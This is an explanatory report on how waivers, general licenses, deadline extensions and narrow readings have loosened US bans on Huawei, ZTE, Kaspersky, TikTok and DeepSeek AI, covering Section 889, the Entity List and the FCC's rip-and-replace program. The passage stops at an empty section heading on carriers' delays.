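# How Waivers and Exemptions Erode Bans on Foreign Technology and AI Models

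## What do bans on foreign technology forbid, and how can someone be excused from them?

A ban on foreign technology is a government rule against buying, selling or using products from a named foreign company or country because the government considers the supplier a security risk. Since 2017 the United States has adopted such bans against Russian antivirus software, Chinese phone-network equipment and cameras, the video app TikTok, foreign-made drones and routers, and AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each ban reflects much the same worry, that a supplier answering to a rival government might have to hand over its customers' data or sabotage their systems. *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security's notice shutting the antivirus maker out of the American market, cites Moscow's legal power over the company,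 the software's deep access to customers' machines, and Kaspersky's ability to plant malicious code or withhold updates.

Governments often depend on the products they ban, or do business with firms that do, so nearly every ban allows exceptions. In *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, justifies such exceptions on the grounds that broad rules fit some situations badly and an emergency can make compliance impossible. It also warns that excusing only some parties can look like favoritism, or be favoritism.

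### Whom a ban reaches

The narrowest bans apply only to what the government buys. Congress writes most of them into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly US defense law. The best known is Section 889 of the NDAA for fiscal 2019, whose full text appears in Wifcon's *Prohibition on Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment*. Part A of that section, in force since August 2019, bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services that rely in any substantial way on gear from Huawei or ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecom equipment. It also covers radios and cameras from three other Chinese firms when they are used for security.

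Part B, in force since August 2020, also covers what contractors use themselves. An agency may not sign a contract with a company that uses the listed equipment anywhere in its business, even in work that has nothing to do with the government. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Expired* (2022) gives the example of a contractor disqualified solely because its office in Thailand runs on Huawei equipment. In the interim rule for Part B, the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020), the agencies in charge estimated that companies would spend $813 million in the first year just learning the new contract terms, though they acknowledged that the figure was very uncertain.

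*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, orders the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it. Contractors may not use that AI to perform a Pentagon contract, but they may use it in the rest of their business, which Part B would not allow for a Huawei router. *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, rightly places the provision in the line of Section 889, but it overstates the ban by listing AI from any company based in China as covered. The text only requires the defense secretary to consider guidance against those other companies, and it does not restrict contractors' use of their AI until that guidance exists.

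Other bans cover the whole market, and they usually restrict sellers rather than users. Kaspersky may no longer sell or update its software in the United States, but Americans who keep running it face no penalty. The TikTok law forbids app stores and hosting companies from distributing or updating the app unless its owners sell it (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorize most radio and network devices before companies can sell them, and equipment on its Covered List cannot receive new authorizations. The FCC added all foreign-made drones to the list in December 2025 and all foreign-made routers in March 2026.

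Export bans work in the opposite direction, by cutting a foreign firm off from its suppliers. The main instrument is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which exports need a license. Commerce added Huawei in May 2019 to stop American companies from selling chips and software to Huawei, regardless of what Americans were buying from the company.

Restrictions on a single company can widen over time. Federal agencies had to remove Kaspersky's products in 2017, the FCC listed them in 2022, and a ban covering the whole market followed in 2024. Each step increased the number of people who might need an exemption.

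### How a ban loosens

Agencies use "waiver" and "exemption" loosely, as ACUS noted. The useful distinction is between a use that the legislature left out of the ban from the start (an exemption) and one that an official later excuses (a waiver). For example, Section 1532 makes counterterrorism a ground on which the defense secretary may grant a waiver, so someone has to decide each time. Congress could have exempted counterterrorism instead.

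Those are two of seven routes by which a ban loosens:

- Exemption in the text: Section 889 leaves out equipment that can neither route users' data nor see into it, so agencies can buy it without asking.
- Case-by-case waiver: the defense secretary may allow a particular use of DeepSeek's AI for a "mission critical" function.
- General license, a standing permission for anyone who meets its terms: days after listing Huawei, Commerce allowed limited dealings with it for 90 days, to give network operators, in the words of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products* (2019), "time to make other arrangements".
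- Extension of the deadline: the TikTok law, in the text published by Counsel Stack, lets the president put off the ban once, for at most 90 days.
- Decision not to enforce: in January 2025 the president ordered the attorney general, in an order from the White House, to take no action under the TikTok law for 75 days.
- Narrow reading of a definition: the chipmaker Micron resumed some shipments to Huawei within weeks of the listing, Bloomberg reported, after its lawyers had studied the rules. Foreign-made goods with less than 25% American content could fall outside the ban.
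- Later amendment by the legislature: a draft that the White House (2019) sent toward Congress would have doubled the two-year run-up to Part B of Section 889 to four years.

One route to an exemption can substitute for another. To extend the deadline under the TikTok law, the president must certify to Congress that a path to a sale exists, that there is evidence of significant progress, and that binding agreements are in place. An order not to enforce the law requires none of that, and a later order, the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, paused enforcement for another 120 days. Amending the law is the slowest route and often fails. Congress did not adopt the four-year version of Part B, and Part B took effect on schedule. The U.S. Senate's *Extend the TikTok Deadline Act*, a bill to double the TikTok deadline, did not become law either.

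Officials, as well as companies, read the bans narrowly. The regulators who wrote the Part B rule took "entity" to mean only the company that signs the contract with the government, so the rule did not cover subcontractors' own use of Huawei equipment. In its comments, the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA 2018) had asked the Pentagon for a narrower rule that would count only systems used inside the United States, or else adopt "limiting constructions" of the words "system" and "service". The rule has no such geographic limit, which is why Mayer Brown's office in Thailand is relevant.

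### The parts of a waiver clause

A waiver clause sets out six things: who may grant the waiver, on what ground, for how long, whether it can be renewed, what the applicant must show, and who is told. Two clauses in Section 889 and the one in Section 1532 differ greatly on these points. The fourth column of the table describes the FCC's conditional approval, which works as a waiver for a named product. Its terms come from the July notice by the FCC (2026) and, for the application, from *The FCC's Covered List*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe.

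| | Section 889, agency head | Section 889, intelligence director | Section 1532 | FCC conditional approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants | Head of the agency | Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of defense | Pentagon or Homeland Security |
| Ground | "Compelling justification" for more time | National security interest | Research; national security testing; military or intelligence operations; mission-critical functions | Product poses no unacceptable risk |
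| How long | At most two years past the start date | No limit | No limit | Routers about 18 months; drones open-ended |
| Renewal | None; one time only | No rule | No rule | Drones need none while the maker keeps to its plan |
| Applicant shows | Full inventory of the banned equipment and a phase-out plan | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | Ownership, supply chain and a plan to move production to the US |
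| Who is told | Congress, within 30 days | No one specified | No one specified | The public, through a list of approved products |

A waiver under the agency-head clause gives time to finish complying, and the phase-out plan, which sets dates for replacing the banned item, gives the waiver an end. Regulators also required an agency to consult the intelligence director's office before granting a waiver, and to notify that office and a federal supply-chain council 15 days ahead, except in an emergency. The regulators expected each waiver to take at least a few weeks and said an agency in a hurry could pick a bidder that didn't need one. The slow procedure therefore helps enforce the ban even when no one refuses a request.

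Section 1532 has almost none of these limits. The secretary must find the waiver "necessary" for one of its purposes and must take whatever steps the secretary thinks necessary to reduce the risk. But the purposes are broad, and "mission critical functions" could describe much of what the Pentagon does. Because the section sets no time limit and doesn't require reports, Congress has no routine way to learn how often the secretary uses the power. The Pentagon could set its own limits, and the secretary may use the power sparingly, but the clause requires neither.

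### Erosion, and what a reader can count

Erosion is the gap that opens over time between what a ban forbids on paper and what it stops in practice. It reduces a ban's effective coverage, the share of the targeted use that the ban stops, sometimes without any change to the ban's text. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) states that Commerce's 90-day license for Huawei did not amend the Entity List. All 69 Huawei entries stayed on the list, and only the license requirement behind them changed.

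Nobody can observe that share directly, but a reader can usually look in the public record for how many waivers officials granted, on what grounds, and how often they renewed them. The grounds show whether officials excused cases at the edge of the ban or the use the ban was meant to stop. Renewals show whether a temporary waiver has become permanent.

A large number of waivers does not by itself show that a ban has failed. By July 21, 2026, the FCC's list held conditional approvals for 15 drone makers and 14 router makers, all granted since mid-March. The ban covers every router made abroad, whoever makes it, and the government uses the approvals to separate suppliers it accepts from those it does not. Many similar waivers may instead mean that the rule was too broad to begin with, and ACUS advises agencies in that position to consider revising the rule. Procedure can also increase the number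 of waivers. Under Section 889, one agency's waiver did not carry over to another, so a contractor with several government customers might need several.

A low count of waivers can also understate how much they excuse. In September 2020 the intelligence director granted the Pentagon a single waiver from Part B that ran for two years and covered whole categories of purchases, including food, clothing and transportation. In a tally, it counts the same as a waiver for one company's office phones. The waiver was this broad because the Pentagon had judged these categories to be low-risk and necessary to its mission. The FCC has also issued blanket waivers that let makers of already authorized foreign drones and routers keep updating them. In May 2026 it widened these waivers and extended them to January 1, 2029, according to the law firm Pillsbury. They are broad, but the devices would be more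 dangerous without security patches.

An approval can also continue without any renewal on record. The conditional approvals for drones were due to end on December 31, 2026. In July the FCC removed the end date, following a Pentagon finding that the approvals should last as long as each maker keeps to its plan and passes updated vetting. Without an end date, they never come up for renewal, so the number of renewals stays at zero while the approvals remain in force. Bans can also be loosened without a waiver. Micron did not need one to ship to Huawei, and neither did the app stores that carried TikTok during the enforcement pauses.

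### Models, weights and hosted services

An AI model is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the program on data. A chatbot is a model with a conversational interface. Most people use models through a hosted service, where the weights stay on a company's servers and users send text and receive answers over the internet. That company can read the text, change the model or cut off a user's access.

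Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, a term that the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* defines by availability for download and local use. Once downloaded, the model can run with no connection to its developer. The same Chinese model can therefore reach an American user through the developer's own app, through an American cloud company that hosts a copy, or from the user's own computer. Only the app necessarily sends the user's data to the Chinese company. A copy on the user's own computer raises a separate concern because it still carries whatever the developer trained into it.

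A derivative model is made by training an existing model further, compressing it or merging it with another. In the spring of 2026 Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2. It later disclosed that it had built the model on Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Customers could not have learned from the name Composer 2 the model's provenance, meaning who trained it and which earlier models it was built on.

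Section 1532 covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek or High Flyer, along with any "successor" AI they develop. Congress did not define "successor". The text also does not settle whether an American company that further trains DeepSeek's weights has made its own model or is still using DeepSeek's. A contractor that considers the result a new American model would conclude that it needs no waiver.

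## How were waivers used under the US government's ban on Huawei and ZTE equipment?

Besides Huawei and ZTE, Section 889 names the Chinese two-way radio maker Hytera and the Chinese security camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. The ban also covers these companies' subsidiaries and affiliates, and other telecom or camera suppliers that the defense secretary reasonably believes have ties to the Chinese government. Part A, which restricts what agencies buy, took effect on August 13, 2019. Part B, which restricts what contractors use themselves, took effect on August 13, 2020, as did a rule against spending federal grants and loans on the equipment.

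The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, pointed out in *Telecommunications* (2026) that agencies may keep using whatever they bought before Part A took effect. Contractors have no such allowance under Part B, so a company that still relied on an old Huawei router could lose its eligibility for federal contracts. This helps explain why pressure for waivers came mostly from contractors and was mostly about Part B.

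### Two kinds of waiver

Agency heads could grant waivers until August 13, 2021 for Part A and until a year later for Part B. Congress attached nearly all of its conditions, including the inventory and the phase-out plan, to these waivers. Since those dates, only the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US spy agencies, has been able to grant waivers. The director can do so repeatedly and needs only to find that a waiver serves national security.

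The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for much of the government, made its own agency-head waivers hard to get. GSA's senior procurement executive, Jeffrey Koses, warned in *Workforce guidance on FY2019 NDAA Section 889 "Part B"* (2020) that banned equipment might be widespread among the agency's suppliers, but contracting officers still had to exhaust the alternatives before requesting a waiver. If the winning bidder said it used the equipment, they had to ask it to check its answer, look for an existing waiver, consult a review board and move on to the next bidder. If no bidder qualified, they had to consider rewriting or cancelling the purchase. Even then, they could request a waiver only if they had no other way to make an award or replace a contractor in time to avoid "mission failure".

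### The Pentagon's waiver

Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, warned a House committee about Part B two months before it took effect. She said a single camera in the parking lot of a supplier six or seven levels down the supply chain could stop a major arms maker from doing business with the Pentagon, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Extends Deadline for Contractors' Ban on Chinese Equipment* (2020). Regulators published the contract rule only in mid-July. The National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group, asked for another year. Contractors hoped Congress would grant a delay in a pandemic relief package, but talks on the package broke down.

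On August 12, 2020, the day before Part B took effect, John Ratcliffe, the intelligence director, signed a waiver for the Pentagon, as the law firm PilieroMazza reported in *DOD Receives Section 889 Waiver from Director of National Intelligence*. It lasted only until September 30. In the memo, quoted in Defense News' *Pentagon wins brief waiver from government's Huawei ban* (2020), Ratcliffe reasoned that because the law requires the Pentagon to provide the forces that deter war, buying goods and services for that purpose also serves national security. That reasoning would let the director exempt anything the Pentagon buys for its mission. Its list of covered purchases and its end date kept the waiver narrow. Before deciding on a broader request, Ratcliffe wanted more information, including the added risks, the steps to reduce them, and a plan for using alternatives to the banned companies.

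Lord gave more practical reasons a week later. The government's fiscal year ends on September 30, when some funds expire, and the Pentagon did not want the new rule to interrupt its year-end buying. Lord also said that contractors needed time to study the rule. The waiver covered food, clothing, maintenance services, non-electronic construction materials and other items that Ratcliffe's office considered low-risk. It did not cover major weapons systems or any work supporting them.

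The covered categories nonetheless made up about 73% of the Pentagon's transactions and 37% of its spending, based on fiscal 2019 data, a spokeswoman said in Washington Technology's *DOD's China-tech waiver targets high-volume buys, excludes major weapons systems* (2020). Those figures are an upper limit on the purchases that needed the waiver, because a clothing supplier with no Huawei equipment, for example, could have sold to the Pentagon without it. The Pentagon did not say how many suppliers in these categories needed the waiver.

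On August 20 Lord said that the Pentagon was not seeking a broader waiver "at this time". By September it was discussing a longer one with the intelligence director's office, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Acquisition Chief Hints Section 889 Supply Chain Waiver May Be Extended* (2020). On September 29 Ratcliffe signed a second memo that extended the waiver to September 30, 2022. Lord had justified the original seven-week waiver largely by a year-end deadline, but the extension to two years came just as that deadline passed. The list of covered purchases did not grow, and a spokeswoman told Inside Defense that the Pentagon was not seeking waivers for any other categories.

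Contractors had trouble telling what the waiver covered. Some learned of it from the press, after contracting officers had already sent them contract changes. The Associated General Contractors, which represents construction firms, complained in *Impact on Construction Unclear* (2020) that the Pentagon had published no guidance on what "low risk" meant. The defense trade group said that most of its members still had to comply with the rule, and industry associations kept asking Congress to suspend it. Their continued lobbying suggests that the ban still had force despite the waiver.

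The Director of National Intelligence had the legal power to extend the Pentagon's waiver again but let it lapse on schedule, so from October 1, 2022 the Pentagon's contractors had to comply with Part B in full. The law firm Blank Rome, in *DoD Section 889 Telecommunications Prohibition Waiver Expires*, told contractors that they could not ask the Pentagon to issue its own waiver instead.

### Waivers for work abroad

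USAID, then the government's foreign aid agency, had a harder problem because in some countries every phone and internet company uses banned equipment. Aid contractors there cannot comply however much they spend. USAID estimated that nearly 70% of its missions, including those in Egypt, Indonesia and Uganda, relied on such providers, according to InterAction, an alliance of aid groups.

USAID's waiver for phone and internet service was also due to end on September 30, 2020, but the agency got it extended to September 30, 2022. USAID (2020) told partners that after the extension ended it would sign no contracts with companies using the banned technology, and urged them to phase it out. A year later it told them that a modified waiver would run until 2028, as Judge Molly Silfen of the US Court of Federal Claims recounts in *The QED Group LLC d/b/a Q2 Impact v. The United States* (2025).

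The new waiver lasted longer but covered less, because it applied only where contractors could find no compliant provider. USAID also put this condition on its grants. Under a USAID notice published as Humentum's *Section 889 Update* (2022), recipients can spend grant money on banned services until September 30, 2028, if they have no eligible alternative, which USAID urges them to document. Each time the date moved, USAID's partners had more reason to doubt the next deadline. But Egypt would have had no compliant phone company even with a firm deadline, and the narrower terms at least ended the waiver wherever contractors had a compliant option.

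The State Department also had a waiver. Cynthia Smith of Humentum, which helps aid groups with finance and compliance, told members that the department was requesting a six-year extension. Smith told Devex, in *Section 889 US Chinese telecoms clause causing chaos for NGOs*, that the agencies' waivers were limited and complex to navigate. Under USAID's waiver, a contractor still had to declare its use of banned equipment, and USAID then decided whether the waiver covered all, part or none of that use.

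The Justice Department uses its waivers to buy banned equipment itself. In some countries where its agents work, only the banned phones are compatible with the local networks. Justice officials told GAO that the department has waivers from the intelligence director's office to buy them and a written agreement on reducing the risks. Agents may not connect the phones to the department's networks, and the department instructs them not to use the phones to discuss sensitive operations.

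### No public count

No public total of Section 889 waivers exists. When Silfen's court took up the question in early 2025, the government's lawyers said that the intelligence director had granted waivers only to USAID, the Pentagon and possibly the State Department. They did not list the Justice Department's waivers, although they worked for that department. The director may have granted those waivers later, or the lawyers may have been referring only to Part B.

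Agency-head waivers are also hard to count. GSA listed those it approved on a web page that only its employees could open. Agencies had to send the companies' inventories and phase-out plans to committees of Congress, but Section 889 doesn't require anyone to publish them. It requires no report on waivers granted by the Director of National Intelligence.

Without a total, no one outside the government can calculate how often officials refused a waiver, or how many companies replaced their equipment by the dates in their plans. The few known cases may also be unrepresentative, because they come from agencies with unusually large purchases or unusual work abroad, and became public through notices to partners, a lawsuit and an audit. They can show why officials renewed a waiver or let it end, but not how often they renewed one.

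Secrecy also makes it harder to apply the law consistently. An agency considering a bidder that admits to using Huawei equipment needs to know whether a waiver already covers that use, and on what terms.

### Whether one waiver satisfies every agency

Q2 Impact, a contractor, was working for USAID in Egypt, where no phone or internet company complied with Section 889, so USAID applied its waiver to the contract. In 2023 Q2 Impact also bid for a place on a list of firms that agencies across the government could hire through GSA. It promised not to use banned equipment on that work but disclosed that it used Egyptian phone networks. GSA removed the bid without scoring it, saying it could not contract with any company that reported using banned equipment. Q2 Impact protested to GAO, which sided with GSA in November 2024.

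In January 2025, Silfen rejected the government's argument that each agency needs its own waiver. The government had cited the regulators' rejection of a single process for all agencies, but Silfen found that this passage concerned waivers by agency heads, who run different agencies and can tolerate different risks. The director makes a single judgment about national security, and Silfen found that requiring the director to repeat it for the same equipment on the same contract would be "oddly redundant." The government also argued that Section 889 has a general policy of phasing out the equipment, but Silfen found that policy only in the agency-head clause.

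The ruling has limits. Q2 Impact would need another waiver to use banned equipment on GSA's work or in its private business. An agency with sensitive work can also state in its request for bids that it will not accept contractors who use banned equipment, even under a waiver. But a company that loses its other federal customers by relying on a waiver has a strong reason to stop needing one, and the ruling weakens that reason for anyone covered by a waiver from the director. Q2 Impact had no alternative in Egypt, so losing those customers would have achieved little there.

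### What inspectors found

Many sellers never needed a waiver because they certified that they neither supplied nor used banned items. Between November 2018 and February 2022, GSA ran nine keyword searches of its online store, where agencies buy from approved contractors, and flagged 2,787 items. Its specialists judged 32 of them, on 23 contracts, to be banned. All 23 contractors had made this certification, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Multiple Award Schedule Contracts Offered Prohibited Items* (2023). The count of 32 somewhat overstates breaches of Section 889 because it includes antivirus software, presumably Kaspersky's, which a separate law bans.

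GSA was slow to act on what it found. It hid banned items from the store's listings, but it took more than three months to amend one seller's contract, and another seller took 140 days to correct a price list when it had been given 30. Ten of the 32 items reappeared under slightly different part numbers, although a GSA official later said that only two of the ten still contained banned software. GSA did not start looking for products from the five companies' more than 400 known subsidiaries and affiliates until February 2022, two and a half years after Part A took effect. It also did not track which agencies had bought banned items, so it could not warn them.

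GSA agreed to all of the inspector general's recommendations, which included tougher penalties for repeat offenders and refunds for agencies that had bought banned items. It cancelled one contract in March 2023, after auditors found banned modems still on the seller's price list.

Agencies seem to be doing better on their own networks. GAO asked six agencies that do intelligence work to search for equipment from the five companies. Homeland Security, Justice, State and Treasury found none connected to their networks. In December 2025 the Pentagon found three devices, which it had blocked from outside access and was removing, and the Energy Department found one possible case. Treasury was also replacing older cameras at one site, though they were not connected to its network.

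These are good results for Part A, with some limits. The scans could miss classified networks and devices that connect only occasionally. GAO also did not ask agencies to look for equipment from subsidiaries and affiliates, because it knew of no authoritative public list of them. The audit covered only equipment held by agencies, so it provides no evidence on whether contractors stopped using Huawei equipment in their own offices. Part B was meant to end that use, which was also the reason for most of the known waivers. The government still relies largely on contractors' own statements about whether they have stopped.

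The Pentagon could also keep old equipment without a waiver, so this equipment would not appear in any count of waivers. In a 2019 inventory, it found more than 300 networked video surveillance devices from the five companies and judged over 40% of them high-risk because they were in secure spaces. It found more than 1,000 others that were not connected to its main network. Officials discussed what to do in the spring of 2021 but could not agree and took no further action at the time. By August 2025, they did not know whether the unconnected devices were still in use, though one official thought most had probably reached the end of their lives.

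### Enforcement

Section 889 sets no penalty of its own, so prosecutors have used fraud law. In November 2019 they charged Aventura Technologies, an American security company, with selling Chinese-made surveillance equipment as its own. Aventura pleaded guilty in March 2024. The Treasury Department learned from an investigation of this kind that its buildings contained banned cameras, which its own checks had missed.

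Rival bidders rarely challenge one another under Section 889. Washington Technology's *Are agencies doing enough to enforce Section 889?* (2023) describes a protest over the Department of Veterans Affairs' purchase of computers as one of the few to involve the law. A competitor usually cannot see what routers another company uses.

### Buyers the ban does not reach

States, cities and school districts can buy the same cameras with their own money, because Section 889 limits only federal purchases, contractors, grants and loans. *Banned in D.C.* (2022), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used state and local procurement records to identify nearly 1,700 public bodies that bought from the five companies between 2015 and 2021. The count is a minimum, since such records are incomplete. It is also a poor measure of purchases made despite the ban, because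 about two-thirds of the period came before Part A took effect.

The FCC narrowed the gap in November 2022, when it stopped authorizing new equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and new cameras and radios from the other three companies for security uses. This limits what a city can buy even with its own money, although models the FCC had already authorized could stay on the market.

Prosecutors have also begun to enforce the rule on grants. In January 2024 they charged the chief executive of a company that sold Hikvision cameras to police departments, sheriffs and prosecutors in New Jersey, Inside Government Contracts reported. The complaint alleges that the executive falsely told customers the cameras complied with Section 889, and that the company asked for the branding to be removed. State and local customers bought about $35 million of equipment from the company, about $15 million of it with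 federal money. Section 889 did not restrict how they spent the other $20 million.

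## What happened to the deadlines for cutting off Huawei and removing its equipment?

Besides Section 889, two American efforts targeted Huawei more directly, and both ran late. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in May 2019, but its 90-day exception for existing Huawei equipment lasted 15 months. From 2020, Congress and the FCC worked to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from the networks of small phone and internet companies. By June 2026, those companies had finished fewer than half of their removal projects, nearly two years after the original deadline for completing them all.

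### The 90-day license

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a temporary general license that allowed four activities with Huawei: maintaining existing networks under contracts signed by May 16, 2019, servicing Huawei phones already on the market, telling Huawei about security flaws, and working with it on 5G standards. A company that wanted to sell Huawei anything else had to apply for a separate license, which the department would deny by default.

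The license was due to end on August 19, 2019. Commerce extended it to November 18 to give consumers time to move away from Huawei equipment, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's client alert *Trump Administration Further Extends Huawei Temporary General License* (2019). A second extension ran to February 16, 2020. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said in a statement from the U.S. Department of Commerce (2019) that customers in "some of the most remote areas" of the country would otherwise be "left in the dark".

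The third extension lasted only 45 days, to April 1, 2020. The U.S. Department of Commerce explained in *Department of Commerce Renews Temporary General License for 45 Days* that rural carriers were still looking for alternatives and that it would use the time to decide whether to extend again. It then extended the license to May 15 so that the public could comment while the department looked for "a permanent solution". The fifth and last extension ran to August 13, bringing the 90-day license to a total of 451 days. The department again cited rural carriers, but it also warned that it might cut back or end the license on that date.

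Some officials had hinted that April 1 would be the final date, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Offers 15-Day Comment Period on Huawei TGL* (2020). Commerce had already set four end dates when it published a request for comments in March 2020, asking companies how long they needed, what switching would cost, and whether any uses could not stop at all.

Commerce made most of its changes to the license at the first extension. Its Bureau of Industry and Security excluded general-purpose computers, chipmaking equipment and anything else that did not directly support a working network. Software updates could fix bugs but not add functions, and Huawei had to certify in writing what it would use the items for. Commerce also withdrew the permission for 5G standards work, although it restored much of it through a separate rule in June 2020. It expanded the license in one respect, adding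 tablets, smart watches and home internet equipment to the phones already covered. Overall, the terms largely limited the license to keeping existing networks and devices working, such as by letting carriers patch their towers, and chipmakers could not use it to supply Huawei's next phone.

When the license expired, Commerce kept only the permission for security research and made it permanent, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *Commerce Confirms Expiration of Temporary General License for Huawei Transactions* (2020). By then Commerce had also tightened the ban, raising the number of listed Huawei affiliates from 68 to 152 and requiring licenses for many chips made abroad with American software or equipment. The chip rule closed much of the gap that had let companies such as Micron ship foreign-made goods in 2019.

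The expiry did not force carriers to remove any equipment. The Entity List restricts exports to Huawei, not imports from it, so a rural carrier could keep its Huawei towers running. But any repair that involved sending American software or technology to Huawei now needed an individual license.

### Licenses for Huawei's suppliers

Individual licenses, which work as waivers for a single seller, mattered more to Huawei's business than the general license did. In August 2019 Ross said that Commerce was not granting any. Commerce approved the first ones that November, and a year later it let Qualcomm sell 4G phone chips to Huawei. The August 2020 rule had left room for this, because Commerce promised case-by-case review of sales of chips that could not support 5G.

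In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures showing that Commerce had approved 113 licenses for sales to Huawei, worth $61 billion, between November 2020 and April 2021. Actual sales were lower, since Commerce said that companies use only about half of the licenses they receive. Commerce approved 69% of the requests, even though officials were supposed to start from a presumption of denial. This was partly because they reviewed requests for older chips case by case, and companies may also have applied mainly for sales they expected Commerce to allow.

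In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, Commerce also revoked several licenses, including some of Intel's, and told suppliers that it planned to reject dozens of pending applications. Under President Biden, it kept approving some licenses, then stopped approving most around the start of 2023. In May 2024, it revoked licenses that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell laptop and phone chips to Huawei. Huawei had just launched a laptop with a new Intel processor, and Republicans in Congress had protested.

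Intel got its license in late 2020. Its rival AMD applied for a similar one in early 2021 and never got an answer, Reuters reported in March 2024. Intel took over most of Huawei's laptop business, so for more than three years the license requirement mainly moved Huawei's orders from one American company to another. Whatever Commerce's reasons, this could look like the favoritism that ACUS warned about.

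### The ban on ZTE

Commerce gave up a harsher ban on ZTE after three months. ZTE had admitted in 2017 to illegally shipping American technology to Iran. In April 2018 Commerce found that the company had lied about disciplining the employees responsible, and barred American companies from supplying it for seven years. ZTE could not build its phones and network equipment without American chips, and within weeks it shut down its main operations.

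President Trump then announced that he was working with President Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business, and complained that too many Chinese jobs had been lost. In June ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept compliance officers chosen by Commerce. Commerce lifted the ban on July 13. The Senate had voted to restore the ban in the defense bill for fiscal 2019, but negotiators dropped that provision and kept limits on federal purchases, which became Section 889.

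The ban on ZTE was hard to keep because it was effective. Commerce had not issued a general license for ZTE's existing customers, so the ban put carriers around the world at risk along with the company, and Trump could trade it for concessions. When Commerce banned Huawei a year later, within days it issued a general license to protect existing customers. Huawei itself was still banned, but the license removed one of the strongest arguments for lifting the ban.

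### Paying small carriers to remove the equipment

Small rural carriers had bought much of the Huawei equipment in American networks because it was cheap. In the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, which became law in March 2020, Congress told the FCC to reimburse them for removing, replacing and disposing of it. The program became known as "rip and replace".

In 2020, carriers estimated that the work would cost about $1.8 billion, and Congress provided $1.9 billion that December. But the FCC eventually approved $4.98 billion in costs, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The agency therefore offered each carrier only 39.5% of its approved costs.

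The FCC approved carriers' applications for reimbursement in July 2022. According to its *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), carriers had a year to collect a first payment and another year to finish, so without extensions the last of them would have been done by mid-2024. Congress did not close the funding gap until December 2024, when it allowed the FCC to borrow $3.08 billion. The FCC began paying out this money on May 8, 2025 and gave carriers one year from that date. It repaid the loan after a spectrum auction in June 2026 drew $3.57 billion in winning bids, according to Krishnan (2026), in *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*.

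In December 2025 the FCC reported that carriers had certified 13 of 126 projects as complete. By mid-June 2026, five weeks after the deadline, the number was 53, or 42%. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) noted that most carriers with unfinished work had received extensions.

The 42% is a share of projects, and one carrier can have many. Viaero Wireless, a Colorado company, has 22 and asked for more time on all of them, so it probably accounted for almost a third of the unfinished projects in June. The figure understates how much Chinese equipment carriers have removed, because a project counts as complete only once the replacement equipment works. Advantage Cellular had removed all of its banned equipment but was waiting for three pieces of new hardware. Nemont, a telephone cooperative, had removed and disposed of its equipment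 but still had to finish its new towers. Viaero promised to remove all of its Huawei equipment by the end of 2026, even if its new network was unfinished.

In other ways, the figure makes the program look more successful than it is. It counts only equipment that carriers listed when they applied, and only carriers with at most two million customers. Level 3, a larger company, received money for less than 30% of its approved costs and has until May 2027 to finish. Chinese telecom companies also remain in American networks in ways this program does not measure. A House investigation found gaps in the wider federal effort to remove them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks*).

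### How the FCC handled requests for more time

The law lets the FCC give an individual carrier up to six more months, and to do so more than once, if the carrier cannot finish "due to no fault" of its own. An applicant must name and document the obstacle, describe what it did to reduce the delay, and explain how it would meet a later date. These conditions are stricter than those for the intelligence director's waivers under Section 889, and the FCC publishes its decisions.

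In March 2026 the FCC rejected extension requests from a Texas school district and a company called WorldCell Solutions, though both could apply again with better evidence (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Rejects Rip-And-Replace Extension Requests*, 2026). It then granted 26 extensions on May 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions*) and four more in June (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*). With both sets of grants, it wrote that it expected no further extensions.

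In September the FCC granted four more extensions, announced in its *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026). Each of these carriers already had a deadline later than May 8, so this was at least its second extension of the year. One of them, NfinityLink, had told the FCC in the spring that it would finish by September 2026, and now has until March 2027. Most of the other carriers with unfinished work had until November 8, 2026. The FCC's next report to Congress, due in mid-December, should show how many met that date.

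The FCC has granted at least 34 extension requests and refused two. Carriers gave specific reasons for their requests and backed many of them with emails from vendors. But a carrier that started late for lack of money can easily pass the test, because the shortages it then ran into were real. Enforcement against carriers that break the rules is weaker. The FCC can demand all of its money back, but the penalties so far have been small. It proposed a $14,000 fine against Stealth Communications for refusing to let inspectors into two sites. A provider in Utah that could not confirm it had properly destroyed its old equipment paid $11,000, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*.

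### What held the American carriers up

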